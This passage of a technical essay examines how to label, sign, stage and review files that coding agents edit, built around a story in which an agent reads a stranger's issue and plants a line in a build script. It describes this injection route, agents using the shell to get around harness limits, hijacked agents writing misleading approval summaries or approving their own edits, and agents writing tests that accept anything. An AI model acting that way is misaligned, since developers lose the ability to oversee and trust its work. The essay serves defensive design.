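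Line labels can't represent a deletion. Suppose an agent edits a developer's 200-line script and removes only the line that stops the build after a failed check. The developer wrote the 199 remaining lines, so they keep the label T. Agent Trace counts a deletion as a contribution, but its ranges can only point to lines that still exist. Under an authorship policy, software that labels whole files would mark the script U because the agent wrote to it. A build server should therefore base its decision on the whole-file label.

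### Who holds the signing key

Madatha's own system, Rel(AI)Build, shows how much a mark depends on its key. The system manages agents' configuration files, records the installed ones in a lockfile, and stamps the lockfile with an HMAC, a checksum computed with a secret key. By default, it derives the key from the lockfile's path. Madatha acknowledges that a process running as the same user can read the key and forge a valid stamp. The stamp therefore detects accidental damage, such as a bad merge, but would not stop a hostile program. An organization could use a protected signing key instead, though Madatha has not built this option.

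The system's audit log has a similar weakness. Each entry includes a hash of its own contents, computed without a secret key. A program that can write to the log could change an entry and recompute its hash, or delete the entry, without the published check detecting it.

Checking an HMAC requires the same key as creating it, so every build server that can verify a label can also forge one. With public-key signatures, the build server needs only the public key to verify labels, and the private key can stay in one place.

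The signing key has to be out of the agent's reach. A coding agent normally runs as the developer, so its commands can usually read any key file the developer can, unless a sandbox hides it. A hardware device can keep the key from being copied, but a program running as the developer might still use the device to sign a false statement. Requiring a physical touch for each signature would help, although a developer who touches the device many times a day may stop checking what it is signing.

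A separate service with its own account on the computer would be a better place to track and sign the labels. It has to work out each label from what it observed. If it signed whatever label the agent sent, keeping the signing key secret would achieve little. Rel(AI)Build's records of which files belong to which requirement have this problem because they rely on the agent to report its own edits. Madatha's system can flag unreported edits only after they happen.

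The hosting platform cannot replace the local service, because it has no record of the agent reading the stranger's issue. It can attest to the push and later reviews, using a key that isn't stored on any developer's computer. SLSA suggests configuring each verifier with the public keys it recognizes and the highest level it accepts from each. A project could similarly accept a U label from any signer but a T only from selected ones. A forged U would then cause an unnecessary review, but a compromised laptop could not make a script trusted unless its key was on the list for T.

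The build server needs the same separation, because a build script is a program that runs there. If build steps can read the server's signing key, an untrusted script can produce a valid attestation for any program. The build service must therefore keep the key in a part that no build step can control. The highest level of SLSA's draft dependency track similarly requires the platform to isolate its signing system from the code of the packages it takes in.

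## Checking labels before a file takes effect

Even a correct, safely signed label on the build script protects nothing until a program reads it and acts on it. A program can do that when the agent writes the script, when a holding area releases the agent's changes into the real project, or just before a tool executes it.

| Moment | What a check can use | What it can prevent or undo | What it misses |
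|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a file | The path, the context label and, with the editing tool, the new text | The write itself | Later changes to the file, and who will run it with what authority |
| The holding area releases the changes | The final contents and labels of all changed files | Every file change in the batch, but not messages already sent or secrets already read | Changes that bypassed the holding area, and later use of the files |
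| A tool executes the file | The exact contents about to run, their label and the tool's authority | Everything the run would do, but not what other programs have already done with the file | Any tool that does not make the check |

Checking labels when the agent writes a file is the simplest option, because a refused write leaves nothing to clean up. Microsoft's example agent does this by blocking the file-writing tool once the context is untrusted. Commands are harder to check because one command can write dozens of files. The operating system can refuse individual writes while a command runs, but a refusal halfway through may leave only some of the files changed.

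Checking the build script when the agent writes to it is also too early, because the developer wanted the edit and nobody was about to run the edited script yet.

### FLOWSH: releasing a command's changes together

Kim and colleagues avoid half-finished changes through staging, which keeps a command's changes apart from the real files until a check passes. FLOWSH uses OverlayFS, a Linux filesystem that puts a writable layer over existing files. The command works on its own copies in this layer, while other programs still read the originals. When the command ends, FLOWSH has a complete list of the files it changed and a final label for the command, ℓ(*c*). The policy sets a highest permitted label *m*(*p*) for each path *p*. FLOWSH applies the changes to the real files without a prompt only if ℓ(*c*) ⊑ *m*(*p*) for every changed path.

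In Kim and colleagues' example policy, *m* is U for the project folder and the temporary folder. It is T for everything outside those two folders, and for version-control hooks and similar files inside the project. An agent that has read the stranger's issue can edit the build script without a prompt, but it needs approval to change a hook. If it had read only trusted material, it could change the hook without approval. The policy therefore causes fewer prompts than a path list that applies to every write.

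If one file breaks the policy, the user has to approve or deny all of the command's changes together. Kim and colleagues give the example of a command that renames an ordinary file and updates its path in a protected settings file. Releasing only the rename would leave the settings pointing to a file that no longer exists. But a denial also discards harmless changes, and the agent has to try again with a narrower command. An approval releases the changes but does not raise their labels, so an approved hook is still U when a later check reads it.

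FLOWSH cannot stage network requests, because nobody can take back data that a server has received. Instead, it checks each request before sending it, using the labels of everything the command has read so far. Even fetching a web page counts as sending data, since the address can contain a secret. If the policy forbids a request, FLOWSH blocks it, lets the command continue and reports the destination afterwards. The agent can then ask the user to approve another attempt.

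### YoloFS: holding a whole session for review

FLOWSH releases permitted changes after every command, so the edited build script reaches the real project within moments. YoloFS, a filesystem that Zhong and colleagues presented in 2026 at SOSP, a conference on operating systems, holds all changes until the user has reviewed them. It works as follows:

1. The agent's commands run on top of YoloFS, so every access to a file goes through it.
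2. When a command changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and records which version belongs to which path.
3. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits them, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

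Reading a secret is as irreversible as sending a message, so YoloFS can prompt the user before a command opens a sensitive file.

Zhong and colleagues based the design on their 290 reports, of which 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks and 83 were weaknesses without demonstrated harm. Of the incidents and attacks with known outcomes, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. About 42% caused harm outside the project, where its version control could not have helped. In 77 reports, the agent used the shell to get around limits on the harness's built-in tools, which is a good reason to stage changes in the filesystem instead of in those tools.

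The researchers then tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as an installer or a code checker, secretly deleted or overwrote files. Some commands were readable scripts, while others hid the damage in several layers of scripts or in a compiled program. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage in the list of changes and restored an earlier snapshot in eight of the 11 tasks.

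In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as a normal part of the job. In one, an installer replaced a settings file and an environment file with production defaults, and the agent judged the new contents safe. Zhong and colleagues count these three tasks as protected because the changes were still staged. However, the tests did not include a user's final review, so they do not show whether a person would have rejected the changes. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and current models would probably notice more. But the projects had at most 41 lines of code, and a deleted source folder is much easier to notice than one bad line in a long build script.

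On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the average number of prompts per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. The YoloFS figure includes only permission requests made during the task. It excludes the review at the end, when YoloFS users do most of their checking.

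YoloFS has no integrity labels, so the reviewer sees the new line in the build script but not that the agent had read a stranger's issue. Adding FLOWSH's labels to the list of changes would fix that. YoloFS also protects the developer by holding back the session's changes until the commit, so a build in an ordinary terminal still uses the old script. After the commit, the new script is an ordinary file, and YoloFS does nothing to stop the build four days later, even if the developer only skimmed the review.

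### ActPlane: rules that follow the agent's processes

ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues published in June 2026, checks individual actions in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A privileged program loads the rules before the agent starts. Each rule names a source, such as a file or a network address, and an operation that data from that source may not affect. A rule can also have a condition. In one example, an agent may not commit its work unless the tests have passed since the agent last changed the source code.

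Every process, file and network address has a set of labels, one for each source that may have influenced it. A new process inherits the labels of the process that started it. A process that reads a file gains the file's labels, and a file gains the labels of any process that writes to it. ActPlane stores each set as a string of 64 bits, so it can combine two sets with a single OR operation, which is fast enough to repeat at every step.

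When an action breaks a rule, ActPlane can respond in three ways:

- **Block** refuses the action before it happens.
- **Kill** ends the process afterwards, so a forbidden write may already be in the file.
- **Notify** allows the action and sends the agent a message.

The harness passes the rule's reason on to the agent, for example that it has to run the tests first. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, agents complied far less often after a refusal without a reason.

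To protect the developer in the story, a rule could mark the issue tracker as a source and forbid any process with the tracker's label from reading credentials. If the agent ran the edited script, the shell would take on the label when it read the script, and the rule would then apply to everything the build started. Nobody would have to list the build script in advance or change the build system.

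Agents can also write rules that further restrict themselves and the agents they start, but they cannot weaken the rules they inherit. A hijacked agent would presumably write useless rules, so only rules written before the session count as a defence against attacks. Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting a fresh subprocess to clear inherited labels when too many have accumulated. The command it runs may still come from a model that has read the stranger's issue, so the subprocess would have to keep the U label.

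### The developer's own terminal

FLOWSH, YoloFS and ActPlane monitor only programs that the agent starts, so all three miss the build that the developer starts four days later.

The developer could run every build through one of these monitors. An alias would cover commands typed in the terminal, but editors, hooks and test runners start builds in their own ways, so the developer would have to find and change each one.

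The tools could also make the check themselves. The program direnv, which loads environment files when a developer enters a folder, already refuses to load a file that has changed since the developer last allowed it. A build system could refuse to run a script with the label U. It would also have to check every file the script includes, and often only the build system can work out which files those are. Each kind of tool in the inventory would need its own version of this check, and old copies without it would still run the file.

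The kernel is an attractive place to check labels because it handles every attempt to open or execute a file, whichever program makes the attempt. It can refuse to execute a compiled program with the wrong label, but it has much less control over scripts, which it treats as data. When a developer runs a script directly, the kernel checks whether the script may run. But when the developer starts the shell and gives it the script's name, the kernel checks only whether the shell may run, and the shell then reads the script like any other text file. The same is true of most build definitions, which the build system reads and carries out itself.

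### AT_EXECVE_CHECK

Interpreters, the programs that read and run scripts, can now use the Linux kernel to check whether a script is allowed to run. Linus Torvalds merged this feature in January 2025 for Linux 6.14, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*. The interpreter opens the script and passes the open file to the kernel with the flag AT_EXECVE_CHECK. The kernel performs the permission checks for running that file directly, including those of any security modules (kernel components that enforce extra rules), and returns success or an error without running the file.

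The interpreter can still run a script that fails the check. *Executability check* (2024), in the Linux kernel documentation, describes two settings that restrict what the interpreter runs. One makes it reject any script file that fails the check. The other makes it reject code that a user types or passes as an argument. Both are off by default. When they are off, interpreters should still make the check but ignore the result, so that administrators can log what a stricter policy would have blocked.

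These settings are awkward for builds for two reasons. Many build files lack execute permission because nobody runs them directly, so they would fail the check even if they were trusted. Many build systems also pass each step to the shell as an argument. With only the file setting on, the shell would run these steps unchecked, and with the other setting on, it would refuse them all. The build system itself therefore has to check the build file before using any steps from it.

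Somebody also has to decide which files count as code. In a mailing list discussion with Xu (2024), in *[RFC PATCH v19 1/5] exec*, Mickaël Salaün, who developed the check, proposed asking whether someone could use a file format to leak or change arbitrary files, or to make arbitrary system calls. By that standard, build scripts, hooks and editor tasks clearly need the check, as do plain-looking settings that can name a program to run.

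The script can also change between the check and the moment the interpreter reads it. Salaün (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed letting an interpreter block writes to the file in the meantime. Kernel developer Christian Brauner rejected the idea, partly because it would let programs make arbitrary files unwritable, and wrote that the applications should change instead. With signed labels, a build system could avoid the problem by reading the script into memory once, hashing that copy, looking up its label and executing the same copy.

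Kernel support has no effect on an interpreter that never makes the call. Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference listed changes to Python, Perl and Bash as work still to do. In December of that year, the cover letter *[PATCH v23 0/8] Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)* (2024) pointed to a proof of concept for Python. By then, CLIP OS, a hardened version of Linux, had used an earlier form of the check with modified interpreters for more than a decade, so the approach can work when one organization controls the whole system. On an ordinary computer with a recent kernel, a developer still has to check whether the installed shell, interpreters and build system make the call. Older kernels can also gain the check, as openEuler's *[PATCH OLK-6.6 0/5] Script execution control* adds it to that Linux distribution's version 6.6 kernel.

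### What the kernel would check against

AT_EXECVE_CHECK lets a program check whether the kernel would allow a file to run, and the result depends on the rules in place. Linux already has several systems for deciding which files may run, and Windows has two older mechanisms that resemble integrity labels.

| Mechanism | What counts as trusted | Does it cover scripts that an interpreter reads? |
|---|---|---|
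| IMA appraisal (Linux) | A file that matches a stored hash or signature | If the interpreter makes the check, or if the rules also cover ordinary reading |
| Integrity Policy Enforcement (Linux) | A file from a verified source, such as a sealed read-only disk image | If the interpreter makes the check |
| fapolicyd (Linux) | A file that the package manager installed or an administrator listed | Yes, if the rules cover opening that type of file |
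| Integrity levels (Windows) | A file or process at a high enough level | No, the interpreter runs at its own level |
| Download marks (Windows) | A file without a mark | If the interpreter reads the mark |

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can either record a file's hash in a log (measurement) or compare the hash with a reference and refuse access if they differ (appraisal). In the discussion of Salaün's proposal, the kernel developer Roberto Sassu wrote in September 2025 that IMA had recently begun to use AT_EXECVE_CHECK for scripts. Neither of appraisal's two modes suits a build script that people and agents keep editing. If the reference is a plain hash, the kernel updates it after an ordinary write, so the agent's edit would pass. Any edit invalidates a signature, including the developer's own.

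Microsoft's Integrity Policy Enforcement relies on properties that cannot change while the system runs. It works well for protecting the compiler on a build server, but people cannot seal a project folder while they are working in it. The background service fapolicyd makes the kernel wait for its decision before a program opens or executes a file. It doesn't need help from the interpreter, but a rule against opening untrusted scripts can also stop the developer from reading them in an editor, unless the rule exempts the editor.

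These Linux systems check whether somebody has approved a file, but they don't record who influenced it. They could still enforce integrity labels if a separate service added only files labeled T to the approved set. Alternatively, a new security module could read FLOWSH's stored label whenever a tool made the check.

Windows integrity levels are closer to Biba's model. Processes and files have levels such as low, medium and high, and by default a process cannot write to a file above its own level. When a user starts a program, it runs at the user's level or the program file's level, whichever is lower, so a program file labeled low cannot run above low. This rule does not restrict a script labeled low, because Windows uses the level of the interpreter's file instead of the script's.

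Download marks come closer to solving the interpreter problem. Browsers attach a mark to files from the internet, and other programs can read it before they open the file. PowerShell, the Windows command shell, can be set to run a marked script only if a publisher the user trusts has signed it. However, the mark only records that a file was downloaded. If an agent reads a web page and then writes its own script, the script has no mark, even if the page influenced what the agent wrote.

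### Block, ask, or run with less authority

When a check finds that the build script is labelled U, the simplest response is to refuse to run it. Refusal suits hooks and shell start-up files, which rarely change and which the developer can do without for an hour. But refusing to run the build script stops the developer's work, and a developer who needs a working program will soon switch the check off.

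Asking the developer is more flexible. A prompt at build time can show how the script differs from its last trusted version and which outside sources the agent had read. It may also appear less often than a prompt at each write, because an agent can edit a script several times before anyone runs it. But it depends on the developer paying attention, and on a build server there is usually nobody to ask.

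The build can also run at once with less authority. The program that starts it would:

1. read the labels of the build script and the other project files, and run the build normally if all of them are T;
2. otherwise start the build in a sandbox without the developer's credentials, with write access only to an output folder and network access only to the package registries it needs;
3. apply the same limits to every program that the build starts;
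4. label everything the build writes as U.

Setting these limits at the start is better than waiting until the build opens its first U file, as LOMAC would, because by then the build may already have read a password or opened a connection. Taking away credentials is a separate step from lowering integrity. On Windows, for example, a low-integrity process cannot change most of the user's files but can generally still read them.

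FLOWSH already does much of this inside an agent's session, including labeling the output of a U script as U. The kernel could help with the developer's own build. According to the patch that Xu was discussing, a security module could adjust an interpreter's access rights when it makes the check, as can happen when a user runs a program directly. Both the module and the interpreter would have to support this.

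By default, GitHub's build service already withholds a project's secrets from jobs triggered by a change that an outsider proposes from their own copy of the project. But if an agent pushes a script directly to the project with the developer's account, the resulting jobs can access those secrets, even if the agent was following an outsider's suggestion. A label on the script would let the build server withhold the secrets in this case too.

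Running a build with less authority fails when the build needs access that the sandbox denies. In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work, and in some of these it blocked a project's build or tests. The developer would still have to answer a prompt, but only for builds that need more access.

In the story, the build needs neither credentials nor the network, so it would finish without a prompt. The finished program would be labeled U, and the developer could try it out in the same sandbox. Somebody would have to review the stranger's contribution before the developer could give the program access to their own files or release it to users.

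## Raising a label after review

Suppose the developer reads the edited build script, looks up the stranger's setting and finds it harmless. The script keeps its U label, because a join can lower a label from T to U but can't raise it again. Every build adds more U files, and a session that reads one of them will write more. In a project where an agent works every day, almost every file would soon be U. The check would then stop or sandbox every build, which wouldn't help the developer decide which script to read.

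### Endorsement and declassification

Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat data as more trustworthy than the sources that influenced it. It lets a tool use a U file where the policy requires T, although U ⊑ T is false. Declassification is the matching decision for secrecy, and it lets more people read the data. Publishing the build script would declassify it without making it safer to run, and endorsing the script would not let anyone new read it. Researchers call both operations downgrading because both move a label down in the ⊑ order, even though people usually describe endorsement as raising trust.

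Once developers can endorse files through either operation, a T label no longer means that nothing untrusted has influenced the file. At most, a system can still guarantee that attackers don't control the exceptions.

### Keeping untrusted data out of the decision

Company accounts pose a similar problem, since invoices come from outside and the books still have to be right. David Clark and David Wilson used accounting as their model in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their scheme, people can change protected records only through procedures that somebody has checked and certified to leave valid records valid. If a procedure accepts outside data, it has to turn every possible input into a valid record or reject it. The system also keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which records, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run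 it.

For agent-written files, the review is the certified procedure and the agent's edits are the outside data. The agent may not run the review on its own edits or change how the review works. A program can check any invoice for a known supplier and a correct total, but no review is guaranteed to reject every harmful build script, so a T label that comes from a review is only as reliable as the reviewer.

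In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification, which limits what an attacker can do with a system's own exceptions. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain that attackers must not control what information the system releases or whether it releases any. Suppose a program publishes a secret when a flag is on. The release is not robust if an attacker can switch the flag or substitute a different secret. Kim and colleagues apply the same idea in an example policy for FLOWSH. The policy lets a command send private data to any server if everything that influenced the command is T, so a mistaken endorsement also puts secrets at risk.

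In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) extended the idea to endorsement. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob submit sealed bids to an auctioneer. Bob submits Alice's bid plus one, without being able to read hers, and the auctioneer endorses it, so Bob wins at the lowest possible price. Their rule of transparent endorsement prevents this by letting the auctioneer endorse only data that its supplier could have read. Nonmalleable information flow combines this rule with robust declassification. The decision to endorse also has to be made in a trusted context.

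Applied to files, these rules give two conditions for an endorsement:

- *D* ⊑ T, where *D* is the join of the labels on everything that sets up the review, such as the choice of reviewer, the list of files, the explanation of the change and any tests.
- *O* ⊆ *R*, where *O* is the set of outsiders who may have influenced the file and *R* is the set of people who may read everything in it.

The first condition prevents untrusted data from causing its own label to be raised. The second matters if the agent has also read the developer's credentials, because the stranger, who cannot read them, could have steered the agent into copying one into the script. In the original story, the script contains only public text, so the second condition holds.

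*D* deliberately excludes the script's contents, because a reviewer has to read them and they will influence the verdict. In Cecchetti and colleagues' stricter programming language, code whose execution depends on untrusted data cannot endorse anything, so their password checker endorses a guess before comparing it with the password. That order is safe for a guess, which the program only compares, but a developer who endorsed a script first would be trusting it before reading it. A file review therefore has to rely on the reviewer to resist being swayed by the script's contents.

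Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a formal reason for reviewers to concentrate on endorsements. They proved that, in programs that pass their type checker, an attacker who can change untrusted data at any time is no more powerful than one who can act only where the program endorses or declassifies something. The proof covers a small language designed for the purpose, not a project with a shell, git and a coding agent, but concentrating on endorsements seems sensible there too.

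### What the developer endorses

An endorsement of the build script could work as follows:

1. A trusted program that the agent cannot change collects the script and the files it loads.
2. The program shows the developer how each file differs from its last trusted version, and which outside sources the agent had read.
3. The developer accepts the files for a named use, such as local builds, or rejects them.
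4. The program records the hashes of exactly these files, the use, the reviewer's name and an expiry date.
5. Before each run, the build system recomputes the hashes and treats the files as T only if the record matches and covers that use.

The stored label can stay U after the review, and the build system would treat the endorsement as an exception to that label. This would preserve the record of the stranger's influence in case the review later proved wrong. A signed attestation could carry the exception to a build server.

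The display in step 2 has to come from the files themselves. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that coding agents often write the summary that the user approves, so a hijacked agent can describe a harmful action as a harmless one. Weng defines a property called Consent Integrity, which has four conditions:

- A trusted mediator builds the display from the real action.
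- The display includes every fact that matters for security, even if the agent has disguised it.
- The agent cannot draw on the display or answer the prompt.
- Only the action that the user saw can run under the approval.

Weng's prototype implements the display and the link to execution but assumes that the agent cannot bypass the mediator or tamper with the prompt. The property covers only the display's accuracy, so a reviewer may still misunderstand what is displayed.

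An accurate display can be too long to use. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that a full log reveals a problem only to reviewers willing to reconstruct it. It recommends restating what the user wanted and showing the combined consequence of the actions so far, with claims the reviewer can check. For the build script, the display could be one line explaining that builds will now use a different compiler setting, next to the changed text and the stranger's issue.

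In *PerMIT* (2026), which concerns agents' long-term memory, a value is authorized for a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or accepted exactly those bytes for that tool. Acceptance creates a new authorized copy, while anything the agent writes to memory remains readable but gains no authority. If the user accepts several items at once, the acceptance covers each displayed item separately. Accepting the build script should likewise authorize it only for a specific use, because a developer who accepts it for local builds may still want a colleague to read it before a release.

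The endorsement should lapse when the reason for it no longer holds. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for an approved call whose effect differs because something around it has changed, such as the object a name refers to. For the script, the most likely causes are changes to its text or to a file it loads. An expiry date is a useful backup in case a compiler or service outside the record changes, but on its own it would allow harmful edits until that date and then require approval again even if nobody had edited the script.

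### direnv and workspace trust

The program direnv already does much of this for environment files, which set up a developer's shell for a project. When the developer allows a file, direnv stores a hash of the file's location and contents. If either changes, the hash no longer matches and the developer must allow the file again.

If an agent edits the environment file after reading the stranger's issue, the developer finds out on the next visit to the folder, even if the session ended long ago. direnv does this without a label or any information about who made the edit, so it also catches the model's own mistakes. However, it also asks for approval after the developer's edits, unless the developer makes them with direnv's own editing command. It doesn't show what changed or where the change came from. The approval has no expiry date and covers every use of the file.

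An agent that runs with the developer's full rights could also approve its own edit, because direnv stores approvals in the developer's home folder. A sandbox that blocks writes outside the project prevents this.

Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, relies on a much coarser decision called workspace trust. When a developer opens a new folder, the editor prompts them to say whether they trust whoever wrote its files. Until they agree, the editor disables tasks, debugging, and some settings and extensions. Their trust then covers the folder and everything below it, and remains in place when the files change.

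Workspace trust is useful for a newly downloaded project. In the build-script story, the developer would have trusted the folder long before the stranger filed the issue, so the feature would require no further approval for an editor task the agent added. The editor's question is also about the project's authors, and the developer would truthfully answer that the project is their own.

### When the file loads other files

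An environment file can load further files, and direnv's manual warns that its security check does not cover these files. If the developer has approved a one-line file that loads a second one, an agent can edit the second file without triggering a new approval prompt. direnv can watch the second file and reload the environment when it changes, but reloading doesn't require approval.

Hossen calls the project files that a run is configured to read its authority set. An approval is sound if it covers the whole authority set, and exact if it covers nothing else. Covering a set of files *p*₁ to *pₙ* requires only one combined hash:

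*d* = *H*(*p*₁, *H*(*f*₁), …, *pₙ*, *H*(*fₙ*))

Here *fᵢ* is the content of the file at path *pᵢ*, and the software sorts the paths first so that the same files always give the same result. Hossen's 5,251 commits show what different approvals would have cost:

| What a standing approval covers | Commits that would end it | Relevant commits it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
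| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| The authority set | 542 | 0 |
| The whole project at one commit | 5,251 | 0 |

Approving the authority set would have required a new approval request on about one commit in ten. The rate varied by kind of project, from 20 of 1,034 commits for policy files to 131 of 277 for workflow steps that call one another. In one demonstration, Hossen changed a single setting that a policy program reads and so lowered the number of people who must approve high-risk changes from one to none. The approved program itself had not changed, so a check of its hash alone passed.

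Someone has to list the authority set, which is harder than computing the hash. Hossen prepared 30 candidate sets and checked them by hand. Eight were right, 12 needed changes, and Hossen excluded the other 10, seven of them because the set could not be completed.

Coding agents were not reliable at this either. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce approvals for four tasks and analyzed 62 of the results. The agents computed the hash correctly in 61 and covered every necessary file in 59. But 16 runs of one cloud deployment produced five different sets of files, and two of those runs left out all 42 files that describe what the deployment creates. Newer models would probably do better than the ones Hossen tested in June 2026, but an agent still should not decide which of its own edits the reviewer sees, because that would break the condition *D* ⊑ T.

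Hossen recommends taking the list from the tool's record of its inputs, a reviewer-approved list, or whole folders. For a build, FLOWSH's record of opened files could provide a further check. It would include files whose names the script computes only while running, but miss files that only a different run would open.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, hash more than the project's files. Their system, ClosureBound, controls agent skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other material for a particular kind of task. It represents a skill and everything it depends on, including packages, tools, models and online services, as a graph, then computes one hash from the items and the connections between them. The connections matter because a skill may later directly run a package that it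 used to call through a sandboxed helper.

Each grant covers one such hash, one purpose, a limit on effects and a period of validity. ClosureBound rebuilds the graph immediately before an action takes effect. If anything relevant has changed, the user has to issue a new grant. If the system cannot identify a dependency, it refuses the action. ClosureBound would cover a build script that downloads a package, which Hossen's authority set does not.

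Finding all the dependencies is again the weak point. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills, of which 526 included files besides the main instructions. Only 21 of these named every such file by its full path, 67 had links leading outside the skill's folder, and none declared its dependencies in the header. The researchers tested ClosureBound on 40 prepared cases and a formal model, without live agents, so the number of new grants users would face is unknown. A build with 300 packages that each change once a month would need about ten new grants a day, unless the project fixed the package versions and updated them together.

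### Approvals that work once

Commey's ZTAC is stricter about expiry. An approval covers one request by one agent, with the same tool and parameters, on the file that the reviewer saw. For git operations, it is also tied to the state of the repository. It expires after ten minutes, and the agent can use it only once. Before honoring it, the broker checks again which file the request refers to and compares that file with the approved one.

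Commey found that approving the text of a request was not enough. In an earlier version of ZTAC, an agent could make an approved name point to a different file, or add a file to a commit after it was approved but before it was made. When Commey removed the checks on the file and repository state from the finished system, two more of the 74 test attacks succeeded.

These approvals suit a single action, such as a commit or a write to a hook, but would be tiresome for a build script that the developer runs twenty times a day. ZTAC's approval also ends when the write finishes and leaves no mark on the file, so the build system cannot distinguish an approved script from any other. An endorsement must permit repeated use of the same contents, which is safe only if the build system checks the contents each time.

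### Who or what can endorse a file

A person is the obvious endorser, because judging the stranger's setting requires knowing what the project is for. But people may not review endorsements carefully. Users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and might approve endorsements just as readily, although a changed line is easier to judge than a command. A team could apply Clark and Wilson's separation of duties by asking a colleague who did not request the edit to endorse it, but a developer working alone can't do that.

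A second model can read every change without getting tired, and Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But once the model has read the stranger's text, its context is labeled U, and so is its verdict. Accepting that verdict as an endorsement would let U data help produce a T label. A project might still accept the risk, particularly if the model can answer only yes or no, but it would be relying on the model's resistance to persuasion. The two models may also miss the same problems. A rejection is safer to accept because a wrong one only delays the build. A second model is therefore better used to decide which files a person should read first.

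Tests can show that the edited script still builds the program, but not that it does nothing else, since a harmful line may take effect only on a particular date or computer. Tests that the agent wrote are even weaker evidence. An agent that misunderstood the task can repeat the mistake in its tests, and one trying to get its work accepted can write tests that accept anything. The label of a test result is therefore the join of the labels of the tests, their configuration and the test runner. If the agent wrote the tests after reading the stranger's issue, a passing result is labeled U and cannot endorse the script.

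The developer can avoid this by using tests from the last trusted version and keeping them where the agent cannot edit them. A trusted program outside the sandbox has to record the result, because a build script that shares an environment with the tests could change them or forge a pass. The old tests will not cover new features, so someone has to review the agent's new tests before they can count towards an endorsement.

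Static analysis, in which a program examines a file without running it, works well for narrow formats. If a settings file may contain only five known options, each with a short list of permitted values, a small program can reject everything else. This is close to what Clark and Wilson required. But a build script can contain almost any code, so an analyser will miss some harmful scripts, reject many harmless ones, or both.

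Weng's prototype shows how large the trade-off between missed misuse and extra prompts can be. It let through, without a warning, 10.0% of 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary programs. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, and each of those would require a prompt. Both sets consist of single commands, so the rates for build scripts could be quite different. The prototype is only about 500 lines long, and a more thorough analyser should do better on both counts. Weng argues that the trade-off would remain, because every program on the trusted list saves prompts but can also be misused.

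A reproducible build gives exactly the same output each time somebody builds the same source with the same tools. If independent servers produce identical programs, none of them is likely to have tampered with the output. This can remove the build server from the list of influences on the program, but it doesn't detect a bad line in the script, because every server will run that line and the outputs will still match. Reproducible builds are therefore more useful after somebody has endorsed the script. The program that the developer built from the U script remains U, but a clean rebuild after the endorsement can produce a T program. A matching hash would then show that the earlier copy is identical.

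### How much can people review?

If a company's developers used agents to submit twice as many pull requests and the share later reverted stayed the same, that would be mildly reassuring about ordinary quality. It would be much weaker evidence about security, because people revert changes whose problems they notice, and a harmful line in a build script may cause no visible problem.

The number of endorsements grows in proportion to the number of changes. At the rate in Hossen's repositories, a project with 100 commits a week would need about ten reviews of an authority set each week. Ten careful reviews a week seem manageable for a team, but perhaps not for one maintainer with an active agent.

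Reviewing files when somebody needs them, instead of after every edit, would save much of this work, because one comparison with the last trusted version covers all the edits made since. The team can also leave sandboxed builds unreviewed and focus on scripts that are about to receive more authority. But a large combined change is harder to read than a small one, so waiting until the night before a release would undo the benefit.

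### Endorsement in current systems

None of the label-tracking systems offers this whole procedure. In FLOWSH, the user's approval lets a command's file changes through, but the files keep the command's label. Approving a network request is similarly narrow, since it only lets one command send data with a particular label to a particular server. These narrow approvals are a safe default because someone who approves an action in a hurry has not necessarily vouched for the files. But FLOWSH also joins old labels with new ones, so an agent's edits can never return the build script to T.

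Kim and colleagues' design allows an endorsement tool, because the user's own programs outside the sandbox can change labels. A review program could therefore set the script's label to T after the developer accepts the script. It would have to make sure the file had not changed since the developer saw it.

The policy that Sistla and colleagues describe for Tether has no endorsement. A file can return to T if somebody copies a trusted file over it, but a developer cannot return an edited script to T by reviewing it and keeping the edit. ActPlane rules can clear labels, although Zheng and colleagues' dataset never uses this option. ActPlane gives higher authority to every rule loaded before the agent starts, whether a person or another agent wrote it. A project that let such rules clear labels would need to check who wrote them and what that author had read.

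Weng's prototype comes closer to automatic endorsement. It analyses a file when the agent writes it and reuses the verdict when somebody runs the file, so a harmless script needs no prompt. It marks files from the network and warns before running them. However, it treats a locally built program as open to inspection because of how it was made, and trusts the build tool without checking everything the build uses. In the build-script story, the finished program could therefore run without a prompt even though nobody had reviewed the stranger's contribution.

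## Testing for missed violations, false alarms and approval load

Reviewers can endorse only as many files as they have time to read. A system that holds back the edited build script is therefore useful only if it catches harmful changes without constantly interrupting harmless work. Researchers have tested FLOWSH, ActPlane and Tether on both requirements, but in very different ways.

### Four measures

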